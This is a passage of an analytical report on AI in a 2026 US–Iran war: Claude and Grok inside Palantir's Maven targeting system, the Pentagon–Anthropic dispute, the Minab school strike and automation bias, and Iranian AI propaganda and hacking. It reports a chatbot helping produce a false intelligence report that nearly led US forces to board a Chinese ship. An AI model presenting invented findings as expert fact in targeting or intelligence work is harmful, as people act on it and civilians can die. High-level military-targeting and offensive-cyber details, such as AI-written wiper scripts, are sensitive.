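Most of these sentences have Maven as their subject and mention Claude only as a component, so a reader can't tell which part of the system produced the list. The Wall Street Journal reported more directly that CENTCOM used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). But "target identification" could mean spotting a launcher in a satellite image or finding the name of a depot in a pile of reports.

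Kevin Baker's *Kill Chain* contradicts the stronger versions of this story. He writes that neither Claude nor any other language model detects targets, processes radar, fuses data from different sensors or matches weapons to targets. Computer vision and sensor fusion detect the targets. The language model summarises documents and answers questions. In his view, the argument about Claude distracted journalists and Congress from Maven itself.

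Baker worked from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, and the articles he cites on how Maven detects targets date from 2021 and February 2024, before Maven included Claude. He is probably right about detection, because Maven already used computer vision for it. His sources are much weaker evidence of what other uses staffs had found for Claude by 2026.

The boldest claim about the language models came from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Katrina Manson that they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS implies that about 100 targets a day were possible before Maven. The two gains together would raise that to 5,000, five times the number US forces hit on their busiest day in Iran. The official may have meant the number of targets a staff could prepare, not the number it could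 strike.

Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the same agency until 2025, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also take in thousands of detections from computer vision and look for patterns over time. Suppose the vision software marks trucks at the missile depot on 40 different nights. Given the list, a language model might find that the trucks nearly always leave just after a satellite has passed. An analyst would have to check this, because language models sometimes describe patterns that aren't there.

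### What a language model could add to each step

The way a language model works inside a platform like Maven explains much of the disagreement. An officer types a request, and the model turns it into a search of the databases. Other software returns the matching records, and the model writes an answer from them. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, one tool lets Maven's users analyse documents they upload, and another gives AI assistants access to an organisation's own information. In March 2026 Palantir described an example in which such an assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps.

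Suppose a planner asks for the most important missile sites within 300 kilometres of an airbase. The database returns 60 sites, including the depot in the valley, with coordinates that somebody measured years ago. Claude ranks them and writes a line about each. The planner could truthfully tell a reporter that Claude had suggested 60 targets, given their coordinates and ranked them, although Baker would be right to reply that Claude hadn't found any of them.

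The ranking still matters. If aircraft can attack only 20 sites on the first night, the model's order may determine whether the depot is one of them. A site could also rank near the bottom because two reports spelled its name differently, and a busy planner may never read that far. Calling this work "search" is accurate but makes it sound more clerical than it is.

In the find step, a language model can search text much as computer vision searches images. It might find a remark about "the new trucks" in an intercepted call and lead an analyst to the valley before any satellite image does. In the fix step, it can compare reports on one site and point out contradictions, such as an old file that describes a barracks and a later report that mentions a clinic. But this only works if the later report is in the database and the request prompts the model to search for it. Language models add least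 to tracking, because following a truck between video frames is a job for computer vision.

The target step involves the most writing. The Decoder reports that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told the Post that AI lets the military develop "targeting packages at machine speed". A package consists largely of documents that describe the site, explain why it is worth attacking and estimate the damage. A model could draft these in a minute, while an analyst might need an afternoon. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

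According to The Decoder's summary, the Guardian reported that Palantir's system recommends weapons based on what is in stock and how each has performed before, and that it also uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be legal. An ordinary ranking algorithm can compare stocks and past results, but legal reasoning is closer to what language models do. The Pentagon already uses them for some kind of legal advice. In his May statement to Congress, Stanley wrote that AI agents on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, offered real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. That is not evidence that a model assessed any strike on Iran. If one did, a busy lawyer reviewing its fluent draft might correct the wording without checking the reasoning.

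A language model has little to do in the engage step. During assessment, it can read the damage reports and list the sites that seem to need another attack, but a person still has to examine the damage itself.

The accounts from the Post, Baker and Batir can therefore all be true of the same system. The fivefold gain could also be true, if it refers to preparing targets and if paperwork had been the slowest part. A claim that Claude itself picked launchers out of satellite images would contradict Baker. Newer language models can accept images, so this is technically possible, but none of these accounts describes it.

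### Grok and the 2,000 munitions

In June 2026 a different language model, xAI's Grok, was credited in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, had sued xAI for running 27 gas turbines in Mississippi without permits to power data centres it uses for Grok. On 15 June the government asked the court to dismiss the case and supported its request with a sworn declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

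In the memorandum accompanying *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), U.S. Department of Justice lawyers wrote that Grok, working through Maven, had "enabled U.S. forces" to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours.

But the lawyers had changed the grammatical subject of Stanley's sentence. The Debrief (2026) quotes it in full, and in his version "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces" to do this. MSS is the Maven Smart System, and "frontier" is the industry's term for the most advanced AI models. Stanley then called the result a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", the government version of Grok. He credited the strikes to procedures in Maven and the efficiency to Grok. Air Force Times points out that he didn't explain how military operators used Grok during the missions.

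Journalists resolved the ambiguity in different ways. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026) credits Maven with enabling the strikes, despite its headline, whereas Common Dreams credits the Grok model. L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* refers to "Grok's Maven Smart Systems", although Maven is Palantir's platform. The Debrief printed Stanley's whole sentence but told readers that Grok had fired thousands of missiles, which the sentence does not support.

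Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) notes that the declaration gives no dates for the 96 hours. Air Force Times takes them to be the first four days of the war. That is the best guess, because CENTCOM's total was about 2,000 targets after four days, and Admiral Cooper's early count of munitions and targets was almost identical to Stanley's.

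If that guess is right, Grok probably had little to do with the strikes. The Post's sources said Claude was the model in Maven at the time. In the spring CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions "to date", and that it was unclear whether any competitor's model would become available in Maven. CENTCOM's running total also rose by roughly 2,000 over four days in late March, so Stanley could have meant that period, but by CSIS's account Maven was still using Claude then. CSIS might not have known about an early classified installation of Grok, and the full declaration could rule that out only if it gives dates.

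A month before the filing, Stanley had credited Maven and its companion system, the War Data Platform, with enabling US forces to strike 13,000 targets, without naming Grok or Claude. By June the government had a reason to mention Grok, because it wanted to convince a court that the turbines mattered to national security. Stanley's sentence is worded loosely enough that he could defend it even if another model did the work in those 96 hours. He may have used Maven's best-known result to illustrate what such models can do.

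Stanley's declaration is better evidence about June than about the opening of the war. He swore that by June Maven was using Grok for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Air Force Times reports that he also said Maven's users processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or up to six million pages of text. Averaged over all of Maven's users, who number about 50,000, that is up to 120 pages each per day.

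### How Claude stayed in use after the ban

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with their July 2025 contract. Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When they renegotiated, the Pentagon wanted to remove these restrictions and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", a label that requires the department's suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months.

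The United States went to war using Claude, which Trump had banned only hours before the bombing began. Two of the Post's sources said the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. According to The Decoder's account of the same report, the administration would use government powers to keep the technology if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the military to stop using it.

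Baker argues that replacing one language model with another is often a simple configuration change. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily", because the department had depended on a single supplier and classified systems take a lot of work to integrate. They are probably describing different parts of the job. A programmer can redirect Maven's requests to a new model in minutes, but only after engineers have installed that model on a classified network and got it approved. Staff then have to check whether the assistants they built with Claude still work. RUSI adds that the separation from Claude also involved people and knowledge, which are not simple to remove.

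The delay suggests that staffs valued Claude's work. If few people had read its summaries, the Pentagon could have switched them off on 28 February and left the computer vision running. But an office would also resist losing its email in the first week of a crisis, so the military's reluctance doesn't show that Claude was choosing targets.

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Baker. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. In June, Stanley named Grok as one of only three models suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. By then, eWeek was describing Claude as the model that had previously powered Maven, though it is unclear when Maven stopped using it. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, according to Ynet's *Pentagon used Musk's Grok AI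 to fire thousands of missiles at Iran*.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon released ChatGPT and Grok to its wider staff around the end of August, when the six months ran out. This change was separate from the one in Maven. The U.S. Department of War's *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil* describes a version of Grok cleared for controlled unclassified information. Fortune lists market research and supply chains as examples of its uses.

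### The earlier raid on Maduro

US forces had used a language model in an operation before the Iran war. Responsible Statecraft reports that the military used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, to prepare the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026. CSIS also mentions this use but misdates the raid to February. It says only that a Palantir system was involved and doesn't name the system, which may not have been Maven. Neither account describes what Claude did.

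The raid is consistent with a narrower claim, that Iran was the first war in which a military used language models on a large scale. A raid to seize one man requires a lot of intelligence about a few buildings, and a staff with enough time could read most of it without help. The campaign against Iran required intelligence on thousands of sites, which staffs had to keep current for more than five weeks. A tool that processes text quickly would be useful for both, but the campaign would be much harder to run without one.

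The war of June 2025 is a possible counterexample to this narrower claim, because Claude had been available in Maven for about seven months by then. The claim gets some support from the Post's sources, who said that Claude had matured over the previous year into a tool that most of the military used daily. This suggests that its use was less widespread in June 2025. Israel's use of language models in Gaza is a separate challenge to the claim, and the timing of American adoption doesn't resolve it.

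### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the clearest known case of a language model affecting an American operation during the war, US forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, warning that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

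The report on the Chinese ship's cargo was wrong. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned US operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the error to the analyst and notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) attributes the error to AI in its headline. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the chatbot contributed to the report and the analyst was responsible for checking it.

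The episode supports Baker's description of what language models do, because the chatbot helped interpret intelligence rather than detect the ship. But it also counts against his conclusion that the language model "was never what mattered". American forces nearly boarded a Chinese vessel during the war with Iran because of a text the chatbot had helped produce.

False intelligence could spread just as widely before chatbots. Baker recounts that in 1999 CIA analysts had the street address of a Yugoslav procurement office but not its coordinates. They estimated its position from three outdated maps and chose a building 440 metres away. It was the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the bombing killed three Chinese journalists. Reviewers had missed the mistake because each check relied on the one before.

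With a chatbot, an analyst who knows little about nuclear equipment can quickly produce a paragraph that sounds expert, which gives people who read it later less reason to doubt it. In the spring of 2026, officials had time to find the error because a cargo ship moves slowly and a boarding takes planning. Staff approving several hundred targets a day may have had much less time to question a paragraph like that.

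## The Minab school strike and who made the decisions

Some critics reject the label "AI war" because they think it hides the people and institutions that chose the targets. Kevin Baker writes in *Kill Chain* that talk of an "AI problem" gives those people "a place to hide". The critics' main example is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. Most of the dead were children, and an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

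Within days, journalists and members of Congress were asking what part AI had played. Baker borrows an idea from Morgan Ames, a scholar of technology, who calls some machines "charismatic" because they draw attention and credit away from everything around them. He thinks the argument about Claude pushed aside two more important questions: who had authorised the war and whether the strike was a war crime. However, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, mentions a letter in which more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth both about AI and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime.

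### The building and its file

The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, according to The New York Times (2026). Iran later walled it off from the base, gave it a separate entrance and turned it into a school. The school appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a note. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that the note went unseen and that the military's systems were not connected to one another. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps records on foreign military sites, continued to list the building as a military facility. Baker writes that nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013, but his footnote cites a 2018 newspaper article about Google, so the date needs a better source. The military had at least six years after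 the analyst's note to correct the record, so the pace of the 2026 campaign can't explain that part of the failure.

The base was a typical deliberate target. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, thought it had probably been on a target list that the US compiled over decades and CENTCOM maintains. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and the sources said the lawyers would have removed the building if anyone had identified it as a school. But a lawyer has little reason to object to a building that the file describes as a "naval facility".

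Commanders had a chance to catch the error shortly before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a CNN investigation in which three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. According to Common Dreams, two of the three sources said the reason was "expediency", as commanders did not want to delay the target lists much at the start of the war.

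The alerts reportedly showed commanders that the intelligence was years old, but not that one of the buildings was a school. This makes the decision easier to understand, but not much better. Much of a list built up over decades is likely to be old, and staff who see the same warning on hundreds of entries may stop reading it.

CENTCOM officers then produced the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's outdated data, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anybody asked for such a comparison at Minab. A reviewer with only the old image would have seen a building on a military base, as the file described it.

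Wes Bryant, who until 2025 advised the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic doctrine. Bryant, who had called in thousands of air strikes, said that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that the first images and data about a target were "just the start" and nobody should attack based on those alone.

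### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count, and *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two United Nations figures. The Iranian state media toll comes from a CNN report carried by the American television station KEYT.

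| Deaths | Breakdown | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents and others | Ebrahim Taheri, Minab's prosecutor |
| 157 | 123 children, 34 adults | The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, September |
| At least 168 | – | A UN communication in July, citing information it had received |
| 175 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 | Baker, March |
| 182 | 168 children, 14 adults | Iranian state media |

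The UN mission's 157 is the best figure available. It comes from a later, independent investigation and almost matches the prosecutor's total, though his categories, as Shalev lists them, add up to only 155. The state media breakdown is hard to reconcile with his because it includes only 14 adults, while he counted 26 teachers. The number 168 appears once as a total and once as a count of children, so somebody may have mislabelled it.

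The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports at least 178 civilian deaths from two strikes on the same day, one on the school and another on a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd. The combined figure could be mistaken for one of the early tolls for Minab alone. If the mission used its own count for Minab, at least 21 of the deaths were in Lamerd.

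### The unpublished inquiry

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Two people confirmed this to The Washington Post and thought the cause was probably an intelligence error, according to the Post's report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo, but investigators also said they did not yet fully understand how the wrong information had reached CENTCOM.

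CENTCOM received the findings of an independent investigation in April, KEYT reports. An official said the delay since then arose because the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps, which the military had to examine further. On 19 May Admiral Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported renewed pressure from Congress on 13 July.

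In October Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth asking him to say by the 26th when the report would be published. Two days later, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the Pentagon still had not released the findings more than three weeks after the elections. There was still no sign of them in early December.

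The UN mission published its conclusions first, finding in September "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Accounts of its report name different crimes: EconoTimes quotes the crime of directing an attack at a civilian object, while Shalev quotes that of launching an indiscriminate attack. The difference matters for establishing who decided what, because the first crime concerns what the attackers chose to aim at, while the second concerns an attack that fails to distinguish between military and civilian objects. According to Shalev, the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

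### Baker on speed and hesitation

Baker argues that the American military has removed the delays in which people catch such errors. An organisation that runs on formal rules still needs people who notice when a rule does not fit the case, but it can't admit this without making its rules look like suggestions. People therefore do this work unofficially, in long meetings or phone calls between offices, which look like wasted time to anyone measuring speed. When reformers cut these delays, they also remove the judgement, and the procedure then runs as written even when the file contains errors.

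For example, an analyst who copies the coordinates of the missile depot in the valley by hand from one system to another may notice that the second system lists a clinic there. If one click moves the whole file to the next stage, nobody has to read it again. Baker draws on Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who later studied targeting in Iraq and found that once a target had its own PowerPoint slide, staff grew reluctant to question the assumptions behind it. They had many more ways to build the case for a target than to test it.

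Baker places responsibility on the people who decided to shorten the kill chain, to treat deliberation as a delay, and to start the war. He thinks people now use the word "decision" for a score that software produces, when it used to mean a choice for which a person can be held to account.

CNN's sources support his view of speed, since commanders who bypass a warning to save time are treating a check as a delay. He also regrets that Maven merged eight or nine separate systems, but the Minab story counts against him on this point. The analyst's 2019 note went unseen partly because systems were separate, and somebody might have read both the note and the target file if they had been on one screen.

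He also writes that nobody was going to search for the school online "at a thousand decisions an hour". But that rate was the goal of an exercise. The school was on a list long before the first day, so the people who prepared the target had far more time.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The same kind of error happened without AI in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during its air war over Kosovo. The CIA had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav procurement office. According to Baker, the State Department knew the embassy had recently moved, but the military's database of buildings was out of date. General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, had demanded 2,000 targets, which made it easy to justify striking almost anything linked to the Yugoslav government.

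On the night of the attack, an intelligence analyst had doubts and phoned headquarters. Someone there asked him specifically about collateral damage. He could not put his concern in those terms, and the strike went ahead. Lindsay, who served in that war, called it "an immense error, perfectly packaged" in his journal.

In Belgrade, as in Minab, the people choosing the target lacked correct information that another part of the government had. The embassy bombing therefore shows that a mistake like the one at Minab can happen without AI.

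The Belgrade case gives less support to Baker's argument about speed. Somebody did hesitate and said so, but the procedure had no place for doubts that weren't about collateral damage. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to consult a source outside the file, such as a diplomat who had been to the new embassy. At Minab, too, another day spent reviewing the DIA's entry would have changed nothing unless somebody had also checked an outside source such as an online map, which would have taken a few minutes and could have saved the children.

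A single precedent also cannot show that AI made no difference in 2026. A phone can contribute to a car accident even though people had accidents before mobile phones existed.

### Blaming the Pentagon or its analysts

Critics who blame people for the strike disagree about which people were responsible. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of analysts who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. These analysts missed the new walls and entrance, and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people.

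That seems right about what software could have done. Computer vision can compare two satellite images of a building, and matching a list of coordinates against a public map doesn't need AI. But the US already had such software when it bombed the school. The military used it mostly to find unknown or moving targets, Albergotti writes, and less to check places already on the list. It is more telling to ask why the military had put so much more effort into finding targets than into checking them, which is a question more about managers and budgets than about individual analysts.

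Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the Pentagon used a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and would have more such accidents with or without AI. Her essay for the legal website Lawfare, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), compares Minab to two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021. In both, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as proof that the target was legitimate.

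Her evidence that the Pentagon knew better is its own recent policy. In August 2022 it published a plan for reducing civilian harm, which included using AI to lower the risk. It then hired about 166 people for this work and set up institutions such as the centre where Bryant worked. A study of more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and Minab was also a misidentification. The same experts found that as special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of them succeeded, so the military had its own reasons to reduce civilian harm.

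Crootof writes that under Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the institutions. She says the schoolgirls "paid the price". A link between the cuts and the deaths is plausible, because a specialist whose job was to look for civilians near a target would have had reason to search for schools beside the base. But the DIA's entry also stayed wrong through the years when those specialists were in their posts. Connecting the cuts to Minab would require evidence that the old team would have reviewed this target.

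Crootof's figures cover the civilian-harm specialists, not the military lawyers who advise on strikes. If there were also fewer lawyers in February, that would matter less for this case because they would have been working from the same file. A shortage of lawyers could matter much more for targets found during the war, which had no file that anyone had had time to examine carefully.

### How speed can produce a human error

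Defenders of the "AI war" label can accept nearly all of this and still object that blaming humans is too simple. Software that produces more targets gives people less time for each and encourages them to trust what they see, which makes human mistakes more likely. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review a target. He also warned that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can have very large effects. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar point about authentication at a hearing in Washington in September.

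A longer target list is likely to contain more errors, even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose one entry in every thousand is out of date in a way that could kill civilians. At that rate, the 85 targets of February 2024 would probably have included no such entries, while the 13,000 of the Iran campaign would have included about 13.

If ten people, each working 12 hours a day, had to check 1,000 targets in the last 48 hours, they would have had about 14 minutes for each target. Fifty people would have had 72 minutes. Either is enough time for an internet search, and much longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described in Gaza. But reviewers probably won't search unless something looks wrong, and a tidy file on a large screen gives them little reason to suspect a mistake.

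In Crootof's view, automation bias has killed civilians in this region before. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. She writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew believed it despite contradictory data. O'Connor says the disaster involved no AI to speak of and that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Both accounts can be right, because accepting a wrong label under pressure is a human error, and the design of the display helped to cause it.

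It is harder to say whether the same thing happened at Minab. CNN's sources say senior officials ignored a warning from the platform, which looks more like impatience than excessive trust in software. But O'Connor writes that US officials cited in several media reports have blamed over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. These accounts are later than Albergotti's, whose sources spoke in March, before CENTCOM had the findings.

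The explanations are compatible if different people made different mistakes. A commander may have overridden the alerts to stay on schedule, and a later reviewer may have assumed that any target still on the screen had passed its checks. In that case, the software contributed to the deaths even though it neither invented nor approved the target. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, warned Albergotti that this kind of over-reliance could short-circuit "critical human review".

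Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He is less interested in whether a human or a machine decides. A military that does not assess the results can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make this kind of error faster.

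The history of Maven supports Lewis, since the best study of its effect on civilians in Somalia had to rely on outside casualty reports. Lewis adds that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. A useful feature might be a simple rule that blocks any target whose last independent check is more than a year old until a named officer overrides the block and gives a reason. If the Minab strike had still gone ahead under such a rule, there would at least be a record of who allowed it.

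The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that CENTCOM has tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike. These changes are close to what Albergotti thought would have prevented the disaster, and they may well stop another strike on a school. They could also give reviewers another reason to assume that a person or an AI system has already checked the target.

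### The Police Park story

People also repeat another story from the war, in which software was directly to blame. In it, attackers hit Police Park, a public park in Tehran, because a targeting system mistook its name for that of a police site. Software that matches words could make such a mistake, and Israel's tools in Gaza did confuse the literal and slang meanings of "watermelon".

The origin of the claim that AI targeted the park because of its name is unclear, and no known target record or testimony from anyone involved supports it. Damage in the park would not prove it, because a weapon can miss a nearby target and attackers can have other reasons for hitting a place. Proof would require evidence that the park was the intended target and was chosen for its name. Even that would not show that AI was responsible, since an officer reading a list of place names could have made the same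 mistake. Until better evidence appears, the story is a rumour and should not be given the same weight as the account of the error at Minab, which comes from people familiar with the investigation.

### What "a human decides" establishes

Admiral Cooper has said that humans always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that is probably true of Minab. EconoTimes reported that retired general David Petraeus said in October he believed a person had made the final decision there, though this was his own judgement and the inquiry's findings had not yet been published. No one has produced evidence that software launched the missiles by itself.

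If the assurance is true, an autonomous weapon did not carry out the strike, and people in the chain of command are responsible for it. But a person approved the attack on the school, so human approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the target. The assurance does not cover what the approving officer saw, how long the review took, or whether that officer knew about the alerts. It also does not explain how the site got onto the first day's list, or whether a software ranking helped put it there.

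Knowing that a human made the decision doesn't settle who will be held responsible either. Crootof explains that people are criminally liable for a wartime act only if they acted wilfully. She thinks this standard is right, but it leaves no one criminally liable for accidents. Even a conviction would not guarantee compensation for individual victims. She wants a separate mechanism to recognise and compensate civilians harmed by accident, which would also give the military a stronger reason to prevent accidents. Without an official account, the families in Minab can't find out which officers received the warnings or what they did with them.

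## Iran's use of AI, its strikes on data centres, and the course of the war

Iran used AI during the war. The evidence is strong for propaganda, good for hacking, and weakest for drones and missiles, where it consists mostly of Iranian boasts from before the war and guesses about what Russia may have supplied.

### Propaganda and hacking

Iran's best-known AI product was a series of Lego-style cartoons by a group called Explosive Media. The videos depict President Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as toy figures, and one from 10 March shows them launching the strike on the Minab school. Recorded Future, which has published the most detailed account of Iran's wartime AI, reports that the group can make a two-minute video in about 24 hours, with an AI-generated voice for the songs. The group says it is independent, but a representative told the BBC that the Iranian government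 was a "customer".

Other videos were presented as real footage. On 1 March, Iran claimed to have struck the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and an AI-generated video showed the ship on fire with jets falling into the sea. Another campaign used 47 fake accounts to spread invented scenes of American military funerals and grieving families. Its videos drew more than 40 million views, and researchers thought hundreds of them came from only two or three prompts.

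It is much harder to measure how many people this persuaded. Iranian diplomatic accounts received nearly a billion views in 50 days, but that total covers all their posts, including any made without AI. American support for the war has fallen, but the fuel crisis and the deaths of US service members could explain that just as well. The fakes also made genuine pictures easier to dismiss. Some people rejected real images of pro-government crowds in Tehran as AI-generated, even though New York Times photojournalists had verified them.

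In hacking, AI mostly sped up work that Iranian groups were already doing. One group gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply. Another, which calls itself Ababil of Minab, reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for deleting databases when it attacked an American vehicle-tracking company on 11 April. The security company CloudSEK used an AI agent to repeat an Iranian group's research, and concluded that an attacker could now get a list of exposed American industrial systems, with their default passwords, in under five minutes.

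Some of the evidence that Iran's hackers used AI comes from emojis that investigators found in one Iranian program's error-tracking messages. Human programmers rarely put emojis there, but language models often do. An emoji can show that a model wrote part of the code, but not that the attack would have failed without AI. Recorded Future found that Iran's hackers still relied on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and software that wipes computers, all of which they used before they had AI. Investigators of one campaign against Iranian activists thought that AI had helped the hackers work quickly but hadn't made up for their poor understanding of the code.

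### Drones, missiles and possible Russian help

Before the war, Iranian commanders often said their weapons used AI. Rear Admiral Alireza Tangsiri, who led the Revolutionary Guards' navy, said this of missiles, unmanned boats and underwater drones. In wartime statements about their attacks, the Guards instead praised hypersonic weapons and large salvos. According to Recorded Future, they mentioned AI only as an enemy asset they might strike. The change suggests that the earlier claims were exaggerated, but it may also be partly because an Israeli strike killed Tangsiri, the main person making them, on 26 March.

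AI could more plausibly have reached Iran's drones through Russia. In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence examined an upgraded Shahed that Russia had launched at the Sumy region. It contained an Nvidia computer and a thermal camera, which allowed it to recognise a target and steer towards it without satellite navigation. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Russia had sent Iran parts for modified Shaheds and given it tactical advice. Unconfirmed photographs from near Dubai's Jebel Ali port also seemed to show a drone with a Russian factory marking. None of this shows that Iran received the version with the computer.

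Admiral Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee in his written statement, *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (2026), that the US and its partners had intercepted more than 6,000 one-way attack drones. That left plenty of wreckage to examine, yet Recorded Future found no published examination of a downed Iranian drone between 28 February and 1 June that identified AI components. If many of the drones had carried such components, somebody would probably have reported it by now. A handful could have escaped notice, and governments may have kept some findings secret.

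Iran may also have had outside help finding targets. Recorded Future cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that a Chinese company, MizarVision, used AI to label American and allied military sites in satellite images of the Gulf, and that the Guards may have benefited. These labelled images would be the closest Iranian counterpart to the yellow boxes in Maven, and would have been enough for many attacks, because a drone needs only coordinates to hit an airbase or a fuel depot.

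Both sides therefore fought with AI if hacking and propaganda count as fighting. If only finding and attacking targets counts, there is evidence that the United States and Israel used AI, but not that Iran did.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates, AWS said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), and another landed near the third, in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

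AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones", with several zones in each region. A bank that keeps copies of its records in two zones should be able to keep running if one loses power or catches fire. This works well against accidents, which rarely affect two zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit both. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, and basic storage and database services failed with them.

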